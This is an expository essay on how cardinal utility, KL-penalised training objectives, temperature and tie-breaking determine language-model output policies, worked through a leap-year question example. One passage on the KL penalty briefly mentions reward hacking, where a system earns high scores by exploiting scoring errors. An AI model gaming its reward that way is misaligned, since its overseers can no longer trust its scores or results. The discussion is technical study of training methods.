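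Forgetting can also make the decision to randomise depend on cardinal utility. Zollman retells a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about an absent-minded professor driving home past two identical barns. She has to turn after the second barn, but on reaching a barn she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home directly has a utility of 3, driving past both barns 1, and turning too early 0. These are the numbers of scale L. If she turns at each barn with probability t, her expected utility is

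3 · t(1 − t) + 1 · (1 − t)² = 1 + t − 2t²

which is highest at t = 1/4, where it is 9/8. Always turning gives 0 and never turning gives 1, so randomising is strictly better than either.

If driving past both barns has a utility of 2 instead, as on scale H, the formula becomes 2 − t − t². This is highest at t = 0, so the professor should never turn. Her ranking of the three results is unchanged, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether she should randomise. Neither lottery dominates the other, because turning a quarter of the time gives her a 3/16 chance of the best result, while never turning avoids the worst for certain.

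### A preference for mixing

Some people may prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone, which violates independence. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested that this might be why people choose differently when the same question is repeated. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, turned the idea into an axiomatic model. In their model, a person picks their favourite of all the lotteries they can create by randomising over a menu of lotteries. They care only about the final probabilities, not the act of randomising.

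For example, a developer torn between scales H and L might value a policy by multiplying its expected utility on H by its expected utility on L. Producing B for certain then has a value of 2 · 1 = 2, and the gamble (0.47, 0, 0.53) has a value of 1.41 · 1.41, or about 1.99. An equal mixture of the two, (0.235, 0.5, 0.265), has a value of 1.705 · 1.205, or about 2.05, so this developer prefers it to both.

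But the same developer gives A for certain a value of 9 and every mixture a much lower one. The model generally requires preferences to respect first-order stochastic dominance, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues observe that a dominated option can never be part of an optimal mixture. Such a deliberate randomiser therefore always produces A when A is available. By contrast, a chooser who fits the perturbed-utility account, axiomatised by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, may mix A with B even though A is better.

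Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show how to detect deliberate mixing. Most models of random choice, including the random-utility account, imply that removing an option from a menu never makes the remaining ones less likely to be chosen. But for someone who mixes deliberately, two options can be useful only in combination. Suppose the menu contains B, the gamble, and a third policy slightly worse than the ideal mixture of B and the gamble. The developer mixes B with the gamble and ignores the third policy. If the gamble is removed, the developer switches almost entirely to the third policy, so B becomes less likely to be chosen.

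The evidence that people want mixtures is weak. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) had 900 online participants construct mixtures of two lotteries, and later offered them one of the original lotteries and their own mixture. Someone who had wanted the mixture should have put all or nearly all of the weight on it. About half of the specified answers in the first part were genuine mixtures, but fewer than 15% of the observations fitted a preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted a noisy choice between the two original lotteries. Adeney also cites a 2024 experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which participants mixed two sums of money. More than 70% of the mixtures gave some probability to the smaller sum, which someone who mixes deliberately and respects dominance would never do.

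A strict preference for mixing also faces a normative objection. Suppose the torn developer lets a coin decide between B and the gamble, and it selects the gamble. They now hold something worth 1.99 to them instead of 2.05 and, as Zollman says of such cases, would like to toss the coin again. Relatedly, Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, prove that for continuous preferences that favour better results, each of three consistency requirements on step-by-step choice is equivalent to betweenness. Betweenness is the condition that a mixture always lies between its parts in preference, so it rules out a strict preference for mixing. The objection is weaker against a developer who sets a policy once and never sees the individual draws, because they never come to want another toss.

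### Outputs with uncertain consequences

Argmax needs a top-ranked output, and so far we have assumed a ranking of outputs. But people often find it easier to rank the consequences. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a quick trip with a very short layover and a slower trip with a longer one. Suppose she asks an AI system which to book, and it can produce only two outputs, "take the short layover" and "take the long layover". If her first flight is on time, the short layover gets her there by noon. If it is late, she misses her connection and arrives the next day. The long layover gets her there in the evening either way. She ranks noon first, evening second and the next day last.

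Say the first flight has a 40% chance of being late. If the three arrival times have utilities of 3, 2 and 0, as on scale H, recommending the short layover has an expected utility of 0.6 · 3 = 1.8, and recommending the long one has 2. If the utilities are 3, 1 and 0, the expected utilities are 1.8 and 1. The best output changes with the scale, even though both scales rank the arrival times the same way. Each output is now a lottery over arrival times, and neither lottery dominates the other.

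With a 20% chance of a late flight, the short layover has an expected utility of 2.4 and wins on both H and L. The ranking is still not enough, because a traveller who gives the evening arrival a utility of 2.5 should take the long layover. This case shows up in the dominance test but not in a comparison of two scales. The ranking settles the choice only if one option has at least as high a chance of arriving by noon and at least as high a chance of arriving the same day. For example, if the short layover failed 5% of the time and the long one failed 10% of the time, the short layover's chances would be higher on both.

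Randomising between its two outputs would not help the system in any of these cases. Argmax is still the right rule once somebody has ranked the outputs. Annotators who compare the two recommendations directly have to weigh an evening arrival against the risk of a lost night, and their ranking reflects that judgement. If they rank only the arrival times, someone still has to decide how good an evening arrival is before the recommendations can be ranked.

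## Sampling with a penalty for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models usually train for the policy with the highest expected utility minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, where β, the temperature, is a positive number that the developer chooses. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give two purposes for this penalty. In training on human preferences, it limits reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring. In training on reasoning problems, it helps preserve the starting model's abilities. Some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes, but Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the optimal policy is then degenerate. In the leap-year example, it produces A every time.

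### The exponential formula

For one prompt, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) · u(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln [ p(y) / p_ref(y) ]

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a trainer can raise one only by lowering another. At the best policy no such shift helps, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same on every output. Differentiating J with respect to p(y) gives that worth:

u(y) − β · ln [ p(y) / p_ref(y) ] − β

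If we set this equal to the same constant for every output and solve for p(y), we get

p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes the same route, with a Lagrange multiplier as the constant. Every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, because the derivative grows without limit as p(y) approaches 0.

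The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

In the example the reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel. With β = 1 on scale H, the weights of A, B and C are e³, e² and e⁰, or about 20.09, 7.39 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives a policy of about (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), rounded to add up to 1. On scale L the weights are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and the policy is about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). The two scales rank the outputs the same way but give different probabilities, so the ranking alone isn't enough to determine the policy.

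The probability of C changes too, although C has a utility of 0 on both scales. The odds of A against C are e³, about 20 to 1, in both policies, because the odds between two outputs depend only on their own utilities and reference probabilities. On H, B has 26% of the probability, and A and C split the other 74% at 20 to 1. On L, B has 11%, so A and C split 89% at the same odds and both become more likely. The system gives more wrong answers on L only because the clumsy answer has a lower utility there.

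These odds are constant because the penalty is KL. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies choosers who maximise expected utility minus a convex cost of each probability. The most familiar case uses an entropy cost, which is equivalent to the KL penalty when the reference model is uniform. In that case, the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. With a different convex cost, the ratio can change when a third option is added to the menu.

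The formula also gives a way to check that no other policy does as well. Solving it for u(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns J into

J(p) = β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

where p* is the exponential policy. The first term is the same for every p, and the divergence from p* is zero only at p* itself, so the optimum is unique. On scale H with β = 1, the optimum has a value of ln Z, about 2.25. Always producing A scores 3 − ln 3, or about 1.90, and the reference model scores 1.67.

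### A ranking of lotteries without independence

J gives every lottery a value, so a developer could use it to rank lotteries. The ranking satisfies three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms (completeness, transitivity and continuity) but violates the fourth, independence. On scale H with β = 1, always producing A has a value of 1.90, and always producing B has a value of 0.90. If each is mixed half and half with A, the first is still A for certain. The second becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has an expected utility of 2.5, a divergence of ln 1.5 and a value of about 2.09. Independence requires the first mixture to rank above the second, because A ranks above B, but J ranks the second higher.

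The mixture also scores higher than either of its parts. Its expected utility is the average of theirs, but its divergence is lower than the average of theirs because divergence is convex. Here the parts score 1.90 and 0.90, which average 1.40, and mixing adds ln 2, or about 0.69, for a total of about 2.09.

By ranking (0.5, 0.5, 0) above A for certain, J also violates first-order stochastic dominance, which the deliberate randomiser of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respects.

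Part of the independence axiom still holds. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, axiomatise rankings of money lotteries by expected utility minus a term that depends only on the probabilities, not on which prize has which. They replace independence mainly with branch cancellation. If two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, swapping that prize for another in both lotteries doesn't change their order, as long as neither prize appears elsewhere in either lottery.

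The last condition explains the reversal. When the common half was A, it merged with the rest of one lottery but not with the rest of the other. If we instead mix each of A and B half and half with C, nothing merges. The values are 1.09 for (0.5, 0, 0.5) and 0.59 for (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B. If we then replace C with a second wrong answer, such as 364, both penalties stay the same and both expected utilities change by the same amount, so the order does not change.

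The same pattern holds, with adjusted utilities, when the reference model isn't uniform, even though the penalty then depends on which output has which probability. The part of the divergence that involves the reference is linear in the policy's probabilities, so we can move it into the utilities. Maximising J is the same as giving each output y a utility of u(y) + β · ln p_ref(y) and maximising expected utility plus β times the policy's entropy. A low probability under the reference model therefore has the same effect as a lower utility.

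Dong and Mononen cite a 2022 experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of participants wanted their choices to follow a stronger version of branch cancellation, where whole sub-lotteries are swapped instead of single prizes. J satisfies that version too. But Dong and Mononen are mainly interested in people who dislike complicated lotteries, and who therefore count it against a lottery when probability is spread over more prizes, whereas J counts spreading in a lottery's favor.

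A developer probably would not want J as a ranking of answers. Someone who cares only about getting a good answer to one question has no reason to rank an even chance of A or B above A for certain. The penalty makes more sense as a precaution against things u leaves out, such as wrong scores for unusual outputs. On this reading, the developer can still satisfy all four axioms, and J is a training objective rather than a statement of what they want.

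Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, try to reconcile the penalty with utility theory. They find it unsettling that a penalty departs from a framework that the theory's axioms originally motivated, and they prove that the penalised optimum is also optimal, with no penalty, for some other reward. An imagined adversary picks that reward to make the best achievable result as low as possible, subject to its own penalty for moving away from the original scores.

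This result is not very informative for a single question with a single answer. The policy (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) gives all three outputs some probability, so it can maximise expected reward only if all three rewards are equal. In that case, every other policy is optimal too. The theorem is more informative for problems with many steps, where an action also affects which situation comes next and the adversary's rewards can differ between actions.

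### When even the unit of utility matters

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. A developer whose judgments fit scale H could also write the scores as (6, 4, 0). With β = 1, those scores give probabilities of about (0.879, 0.119, 0.002) instead of (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). The chance of a wrong answer falls from 3.5% to 0.2%, although the developer's views on lotteries haven't changed.

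Moving the zero is harmless. If we add 10 to every score, every weight grows by the same factor, e¹⁰ when β = 1, and the factor cancels when we divide by the sum. To see that nothing else is harmless, divide the formula for one output by the formula for another and take logarithms:

u(y) − u(z) = β · ln [ p(y)/p_ref(y) ] − β · ln [ p(z)/p_ref(z) ]

With β and the reference model fixed, the policy determines every difference between utilities, not only the ratios of these differences. Two sets of utilities that lead to the same policy can therefore differ only by a constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that adding such constants also leaves the policy unchanged under a family of other penalties. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that rescaling the utilities does change the policy.

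The reason is that β must be in units of utility, because KL divergence is a pure number and J subtracts β times that number from a utility. With β = 1 on scale H, the developer accepts an extra unit of divergence if it raises expected utility by more than 1, which is a third of the utility difference between C and A. The axioms don't determine this exchange rate, because they don't involve a reference model.

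If β may change along with the scores, the scores are again measured on an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. The scores (6, 4, 0) with β = 2 give the same policy as (3, 2, 0) with β = 1, because the formula contains only the ratio u/β. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version for the choosers they study. If two pairs of utility and cost functions describe the same choices, and those choices are varied enough, then the utilities differ only in zero and unit, and the cost scales by the same factor as the utility. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), which infers rewards from behaviour, has to make the same two choices. It centres the rewards to set the zero, and fixes their overall size by convention to separate them from the temperature.

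Developers often treat β as a free parameter. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares the results of training with a range of penalty weights. A developer who picks the policy they like best from such a range never has to choose a unit for the reward.

The position of B is still needed. As β varies, scale H produces a family of policies in which the logarithm of the odds of A against B is always half that of B against C. In the family from scale L, it is always twice that of B against C. The two families share only the reference model, which both approach as β grows without limit. Both also approach the policy of always producing A as β goes to zero. For any β between these extremes, adjusting the temperature cannot correct for misplacing B.

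### A budget instead of a penalty

A developer can also cap the divergence and maximize expected utility under the cap. For example, the cap could be ln 1.5, about 0.405, which is the divergence of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the policy that results from filtering every wrong answer out of the reference model. The best policy under this cap is again exponential, with β set so that the policy's divergence equals the cap. On scale H, β is about 0.95 and the policy is (0.717, 0.252, 0.031). On scale L, β is about 1.29 and the policy is (0.764, 0.162, 0.074).

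Doubling the scores now leaves the policy unchanged, because the β that uses up the budget also doubles. But H and L still lead to different policies. The policy from H is correct 96.9% of the time and the policy from L 92.6%, but the policy from L produces A more often, so neither dominates the other.

No policy under the cap dominates all others. The highest possible chance of a correct answer is 1, and only (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches it. The highest possible chance of A is about 0.773, in a policy that splits the remainder equally between B and C. As B's utility falls from just below A's to just above C's, the best policy moves from the first to the second. The same conflict arises for every cap above zero and below ln 3, the smallest cap that allows always choosing A, so a ranking can't settle the choice under any of these caps.

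Using the wrong scale lowers expected utility only slightly in this example. If the developer's utilities are those of L but the trainer uses H, expected utility under the cap is 2.40 instead of 2.45. In the opposite case it is 2.62 instead of 2.66. The effect on errors is larger, since the policy for L gives more than twice as many wrong answers as the policy for H.

With only two outputs, a cap does make the ranking sufficient. Suppose the system can produce only A and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2. If A is better, the trainer raises its probability until the policy reaches the cap. With a cap of 0.2, that happens at about 0.805, whether A is slightly or vastly better than C. Under a penalty with β = 1, a utility gap of 3 between A and C gives A a probability of 0.953, and a gap of 1 gives it 0.731. A larger gap moves the policy further from the reference model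 under a penalty, so the trainer has to know the size of the gap as well as the ranking.

| Rule | Changes to the scores that never affect the policy | Numbers needed for n outputs, besides their order |
|---|---|---|
| Always produce the top output | Any increasing transformation | 0 |
| KL budget that rules out always producing the top output | New zero, new unit | n − 2 |
| KL penalty with β fixed | New zero | n − 1 |

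The budget requires as many numbers as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does, and the penalty requires one more.

With several prompts, the information needed about rewards also depends on whether the prompts share a divergence budget. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* considers policies calibrated to a fixed divergence over the whole population of prompts. These policies stay the same if a separate constant is added to the rewards on each prompt and all rewards are multiplied by one common positive factor. Whitfill and Slocum found that a developer's preferences over policies determine rewards up to these same changes, so a shared budget requires exactly the information in those preferences.

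The second prompt, about the length of February in a leap year, has two possible replies. Under a shared budget, halving the rewards for February moves some of the permitted divergence to the first prompt, where it now raises the expected reward more. If each prompt has its own budget, the halving has no effect, because the order of two outputs is enough to determine their probabilities once the budget is fixed. A trainer who sets separate budgets doesn't have to decide how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with one on the other. But the system may then move just as far from the reference model on trivial questions as on important ones.

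### Increasing transformations that change the optimum

Wang and colleagues ask whether some increasing transformation of a reward is better than the others. Their rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers one output to another with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first output's reward minus the second's.

They call an output good if it would be preferred to a chosen comparison output, and they want a policy that samples from the reference model's outputs given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each reference probability by the chance that the output is good. The exponential formula does the same thing when β = 1 and the utility is the logarithm of that chance:

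u = ln σ(r − r₀)

where r is the output's Bradley–Terry score and r₀ is the comparison output's.

The transformation matters most for outputs that are already good. Suppose one output beats the comparison output 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10 if it uses raw scores, but only by about 1.01 if it uses transformed scores. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between the two outputs, and that a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

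Suppose the numbers of scale H were Bradley–Terry scores, with B as the comparison output. The transformed scores for A, B and C would be about −0.31, −0.69 and −2.13, and with β = 1 the policy would be (0.541, 0.370, 0.088). The transformation shrinks the distance between A and C from 3 to 1.81, which a lower β could offset. It also moves B from two thirds to 79% of the way up from C to A, and changing β cannot reverse that. The transformed scores also depend on the comparison output, so the zero of the original scores matters before a curved transformation, although it doesn't matter in the exponential formula.

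The spacing also matters when developers add scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues compare an output that beats the comparison output 90% of the time on both qualities with one that wins 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. With transformed scores, the formula favours the balanced output by a factor of about 1.8.

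In experiments with a small language model, Wang and colleagues obtained higher win rates at the same divergence from the reference model by using transformed rewards. One of their measures for helpfulness is how often outputs beat the 85th percentile of the reference model's outputs. The transformation uses the same comparison point, so this measure is likely to favour their method. A second measure, the win rate against random outputs of the reference model, doesn't have this problem. The results show that the spacing of the scores matters in practice, but they don't show that the logarithm of a win probability is anyone's utility.

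Changing the penalty can have the same effect as changing the scores. The divergence in J takes its average under the policy, and machine-learning researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and takes its average under the reference model. Zhang and Ba show that with forward KL the optimal policy is

p(y) = p_ref(y) · β / (λ − u(y))

where λ is a number above the highest utility that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also give the optimum for several other penalties, including Pearson's χ², which averages the squared relative changes in the outputs' probabilities. It makes the policy linear in the utilities, as long as no probability reaches zero.

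| Penalty, with β = 1 | Policy on scale H | Policy on scale L |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) |
| Forward KL | (0.681, 0.224, 0.096) | (0.766, 0.137, 0.097) |
| Pearson's χ² | (0.556, 0.389, 0.056) | (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) |

All three penalties give different policies on H and L. Zhang and Ba prove that the forward-KL policy is also the reverse-KL policy for a different reward, −β · ln(λ − u) plus a constant. This reward increases with u, so it keeps the ranking. It is also convex in u, so it widens the gaps between high scores relative to those between low scores.

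On scale H, λ is about 3.49, and the new reward puts B only 43% of the way from C to A. A developer with H in mind prefers a certain B to a coin toss between A and C, while someone whose utilities matched the new reward would prefer the coin toss. Swapping the direction of the divergence therefore changes the optimal policy as much as a real change of mind about B would.

A third example is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k independent outputs, which suits a user who can generate several answers and keep one. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for max@k under a KL penalty is again the ordinary optimum for an increasing transformation of the reward. The transformation depends on the optimal policy itself, so a trainer generally has to compute it numerically.

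With two outputs per question on scale H and β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.592, 0.262 and 0.146. C is four times as likely as under the ordinary objective because a wrong answer does less harm when the user can discard it. On scale L, the optimal probabilities are about 0.676, 0.185 and 0.140. In the transformed reward for scale H, B lies 42% of the way from C to A, down from two thirds, because a B adds nothing when the other output is an A.

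Matrenok and colleagues find that when every output is either right or wrong, optimising for the best of k outputs is the same as optimising for one output with a different β for each prompt. Suppose A and B are right, with a reward of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of 0. With β = 1, optimising for one output makes the system right 84% of the time. Optimising for the best of two makes it right 76% of the time, the same as optimising for one output with β = 2.1.

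When rewards have only two grades, stretching or shrinking the gap between them has the same effect as changing the temperature β. This exact equivalence fails for continuous rewards. Even three grades have two gaps, and a transformation can change one relative to the other. The exact spacing still matters less at low temperatures. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves for one class of transformed rewards that the optimal policies converge as β goes to zero.

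## Lowering the temperature to zero

As β falls, the exponential policies for scales H and L both approach the policy that always produces A. The spacing of the scores determines how low β must be before the difference between the two policies is negligible.

### Where the probability goes

Dividing the exponential formula for one output by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves

p(y) / p(z) = [ p_ref(y) / p_ref(z) ] · exp( −[u(z) − u(y)] / β )

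If z is better than y, the exponent falls without limit as β approaches zero, so the ratio goes to zero. Every output that is worse than the best one therefore loses all its probability. If y and z are equally good, the exponential is 1 at every temperature, and their odds stay equal to the reference model's odds. With finitely many outputs, all the probability ends up on the set T of top-ranked outputs, where each has

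p(y) = p_ref(y) / p_ref(T)

Applying an increasing transformation to the utilities doesn't change T or the reference model. The limit therefore depends only on a ranking that records ties and, if outputs tie for the top, on the reference model's odds among them.

Suppose "366" and "366 days" tie for first place, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. As β goes to zero, their probabilities under the policy approach 0.75 and 0.25. The policy favors the shorter answer only because the reference model does. A tiny difference in score would change this limit completely but hardly affect the policy at higher temperatures. If "366 days" scored 0.01 higher, the limit would put all the probability on it, but at β = 0.1 "366" would still be about 2.7 times as likely, rather than 3 times. The two would be equally likely only at β of about 0.009.

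Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for finite problems with many steps. The limit is the policy with the smallest divergence from the reference among those with the highest expected reward. They also point out that the penalty can rule out the best option. If the reference model never produces A, the penalized policy won't produce it at any temperature, and the limit is B.

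With several steps there is a second natural way to split ties. For example, a system might write two tokens, with a reference model that gives two options equal probability at each step. If the first token is X, both continuations are right, but if it is Y, only one is. The three right answers each have a reference probability of 1/4, so in the limit each gets 1/3 and the system starts with X two thirds of the time. The second way is to discard, at each step, the tokens that can't lead to a right answer and keep the reference odds among the rest. The system then starts with X half the time. Jhaveri and colleagues prefer this second limit because it preserves more variety at each step. To reach it, they use one temperature to estimate how good each action is and another to choose among actions, and the first has to fall faster. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine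 which split to use.

### The example at three temperatures

| β | Policy on scale H | Policy on scale L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) | (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) |
| 0.5 | (0.879, 0.119, 0.002) | (0.980, 0.018, 0.002) |
| 0.1 | (0.99995, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴) | (0.999999998, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Limit at 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

At β = 0.1, B's odds against A are about 4.5 in 100,000 on scale H and 2 in a billion on scale L. A user would never notice the difference, but it is larger in relative terms than at β = 1. The odds are e^(−1/β) on H and e^(−2/β) on L, so the ratio between them is e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The ratio exceeds 1 at every finite temperature above zero, so B's position on the scale affects the policy at all of them.

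### How low is low enough

Suppose the developer wants the system to miss A at most 1% of the time. Solving the exponential formula for β gives a highest permissible temperature of about 0.22 on scale H and 0.43 on scale L. A developer who knows only the gap between A and the runner-up can use a cruder bound. With equal reference probabilities, B and C are each at most e^(−gap/β) times as likely as A, so it is enough that

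2 · e^(−gap/β) ≤ 0.01

This gives a β of about 0.19 on H and 0.38 on L. If the developer sets β to 0.38 and the scores are actually those of H, the system misses A about 6.7% of the time.

More generally, if the reference model gives the best output a probability of q, the chance of missing it is at most (1 − q)/q · e^(−gap/β). If the best output is a long answer that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, the safe temperature on scale H drops from 0.19 to about 0.054. A trainer who uses one β for all prompts has to know the smallest gap between the best and second-best outputs on any prompt, which may be unknown for a learned reward model.

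A developer who has only a ranking can get around this by scoring the outputs 3, 2 and 1, which sets the gap to 1, and setting β to 0.19. The system will then produce A at least 99% of the time, whatever the real utilities are, because the formula uses the gaps between the scores the developer chose. But the remaining probability is divided between the other two outputs using an even spacing that nobody judged to be right.

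The gap also matters less if the developer is worried about lost utility rather than how often the system fails to produce A. Always producing A scores u(A) − β · ln 3 on the penalised objective, and the exponential policy scores at least as much. Since the penalty is never negative, the exponential policy's expected utility is also at least u(A) − β · ln 3, so it loses at most 1.1 · β whatever B's score is. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding argument for an entropy bonus, which is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. If B's score were 2.99, nearly equal to A's, the system would produce B about 47.5% of the time at β = 0.1, but the expected loss would be less than 0.005.

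This bound shrinks only in proportion to β, but the true loss eventually shrinks much faster. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove that in problems with many steps, the error falls exponentially in 1/β, at a rate that depends on the problem. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no better analysis could remove that dependence. In the leap-year example, the rate is the gap between the top two utilities, which is 1 on scale H and 2 on scale L.

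The same distinction affects how much preference data a developer has to collect. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) defines temperature-zero regret as the reward lost by producing the response that a learned reward model scores highest instead of the truly best one. If the truth is H and the reward model has learned L, this regret is zero because both rank A first. However, the policy trained on L scores about 0.065 below the optimum on the penalised objective at β = 1.

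Kang proves that, with a fixed set of comparisons, temperature-zero regret falls exponentially as the set grows. The earlier guarantees he cites for the penalised objective fall only in proportion to one over the size of the set. His result assumes that the best response leads every other by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. Without such a margin, the learner might need arbitrarily many comparisons to separate the top two responses, so the exponential rate depends partly on excluding the hard cases.

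### The order among vanishing probabilities

The probabilities of B and C both approach zero in the limit, but C becomes negligible compared with B, just as B becomes negligible compared with A. This happens on every scale with the same ranking, because each ratio of probabilities depends on a positive gap divided by β.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, represent orders of this kind by replacing a single probability distribution with a list of them. A chooser compares options by expected utility under the first distribution, and uses the next only if the options tie. Their example is a die that might land on a face, on an edge or on a corner, where each possibility is infinitely less likely than the one before. A $1 bet on face 2 or any edge is better than a $1 bet on face 1, but raising the prize for face 1 by any amount,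 however small, reverses the preference. No prize for face 1 makes the bets equally good, which violates continuity. Utility is still measured on an ordinary interval scale, and only the probabilities come in levels.

For the leap-year system, the list is A for certain, then B for certain, then C for certain. Suppose the developer could add, with no downside, a warning that appears only when the system answers 365. If A is certain, ordinary expected utility gives no reason to add it. Under the list, adding the warning and leaving it out tie at the first two levels, but adding it is better at the third.

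Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, connect such lists to sequences of ordinary distributions. Applied to this example, their construction writes the policy as

(1 − r₁) · A + r₁ · [ (1 − r₂) · B + r₂ · C ]

where r₁ is the chance of missing A, r₂ is the chance that a miss is C, and both shrink to zero. At β = 0.1, r₁ is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and r₂ about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ on scale H. On scale L the two numbers trade places. The list of distributions is the same for both scales, and the position of B survives only in the speeds at which r₁ and r₂ shrink.

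Those speeds become visible when the system answers twice, independently. At β = 0.1 on scale H, two clumsy answers are about 11,000 times as likely as one clear answer and one wrong one. On scale L, one clear and one wrong answer is about 44,000 times as likely as two clumsy ones. The comparison depends on whether 2 · u(B) is larger than u(A) + u(C), the same condition that decides between B for certain and the coin toss. So the ranking fixes the order in which single outputs vanish, but not the order for pairs. Blume and colleagues also offer a version with infinitely small numbers, which they find clearer for independent events. This version can represent the difference between the scales. If B's odds against A are ε, then C's are ε³ on H and ε to the power 1.5 on L.

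The exponential policy also resembles proper equilibrium, an idea from game theory about how players make mistakes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium also requires the strategies to make sense when players occasionally make mistakes. Myerson narrowed this further to proper equilibrium in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones. For a small number ε, any strategy with a lower expected payoff gets at most ε times the probability of a better one, and ε then goes to zero.

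With a uniform reference model, the exponential policy meets this condition with ε equal to e^(−smallest step/β). The smallest step is 1 on both scales, so at β = 0.1 both give ε = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Blume and colleagues show that proper equilibrium amounts to players holding lists in which an opponent's worse actions are infinitely less likely than better ones. The condition uses only the order of the strategies, but in a game that order comes from expected payoffs, which require cardinal utility.

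Kleppe, Borm and Hendrikx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson's account gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer than harmless ones, and they try to derive one from the players' own strategic choices. For the exponential policy, the reason is the KL penalty. The policy gives probability to outputs other than A only to stay close to the reference model, and C has lower utility than B. Errors from other causes needn't follow this pattern. For example, a system that has learned a false fact about calendars may answer 365 far more often than it rambles.

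Comparing slips across prompts takes still more information. In the two-prompt example, the wrong reply about February loses 1.5 units of utility. As a shared β falls to zero, a clumsy answer about the year becomes infinitely more likely than that wrong reply if it loses 1, as on H, and infinitely less likely if it loses 2, as on L. In games with three or more players, similar comparisons arise between slips by different players. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* supplements Myerson's condition with restrictions on these comparisons. They imply that every player regards any slip that doesn't lower the utility of the player making it as more likely than any slip that does, even if different players make the two slips.

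### The other temperature

Users of language models know temperature as a setting for generating text. This decoding temperature, T, divides the log-probabilities that a trained model gives to the possible next tokens, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This calculation uses no utilities. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes decoding temperature from β, which weights the training objective's penalty for departing from the policy that produced the training data. Any decoding temperature used to generate that data is part of that policy.

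Lowering T is equivalent to lowering β if the reference model is uniform and T applies to whole outputs. Decoding at T from a policy trained at β then gives the exponential policy at temperature β · T. With any other reference model, a low T amplifies differences in the reference probabilities as well as differences in utility. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Training at β = 1 on scale H gives A about 42%, B 46% and C 12%. Lowering T to zero then makes the system always produce B, while lowering β to zero would have made it always produce A. On scale L, the trained policy gives A 59%, so lowering T to zero makes the system always produce A. The most likely output of a trained model can therefore depend on the spacing of the scores, even though the best output depends only on their order.

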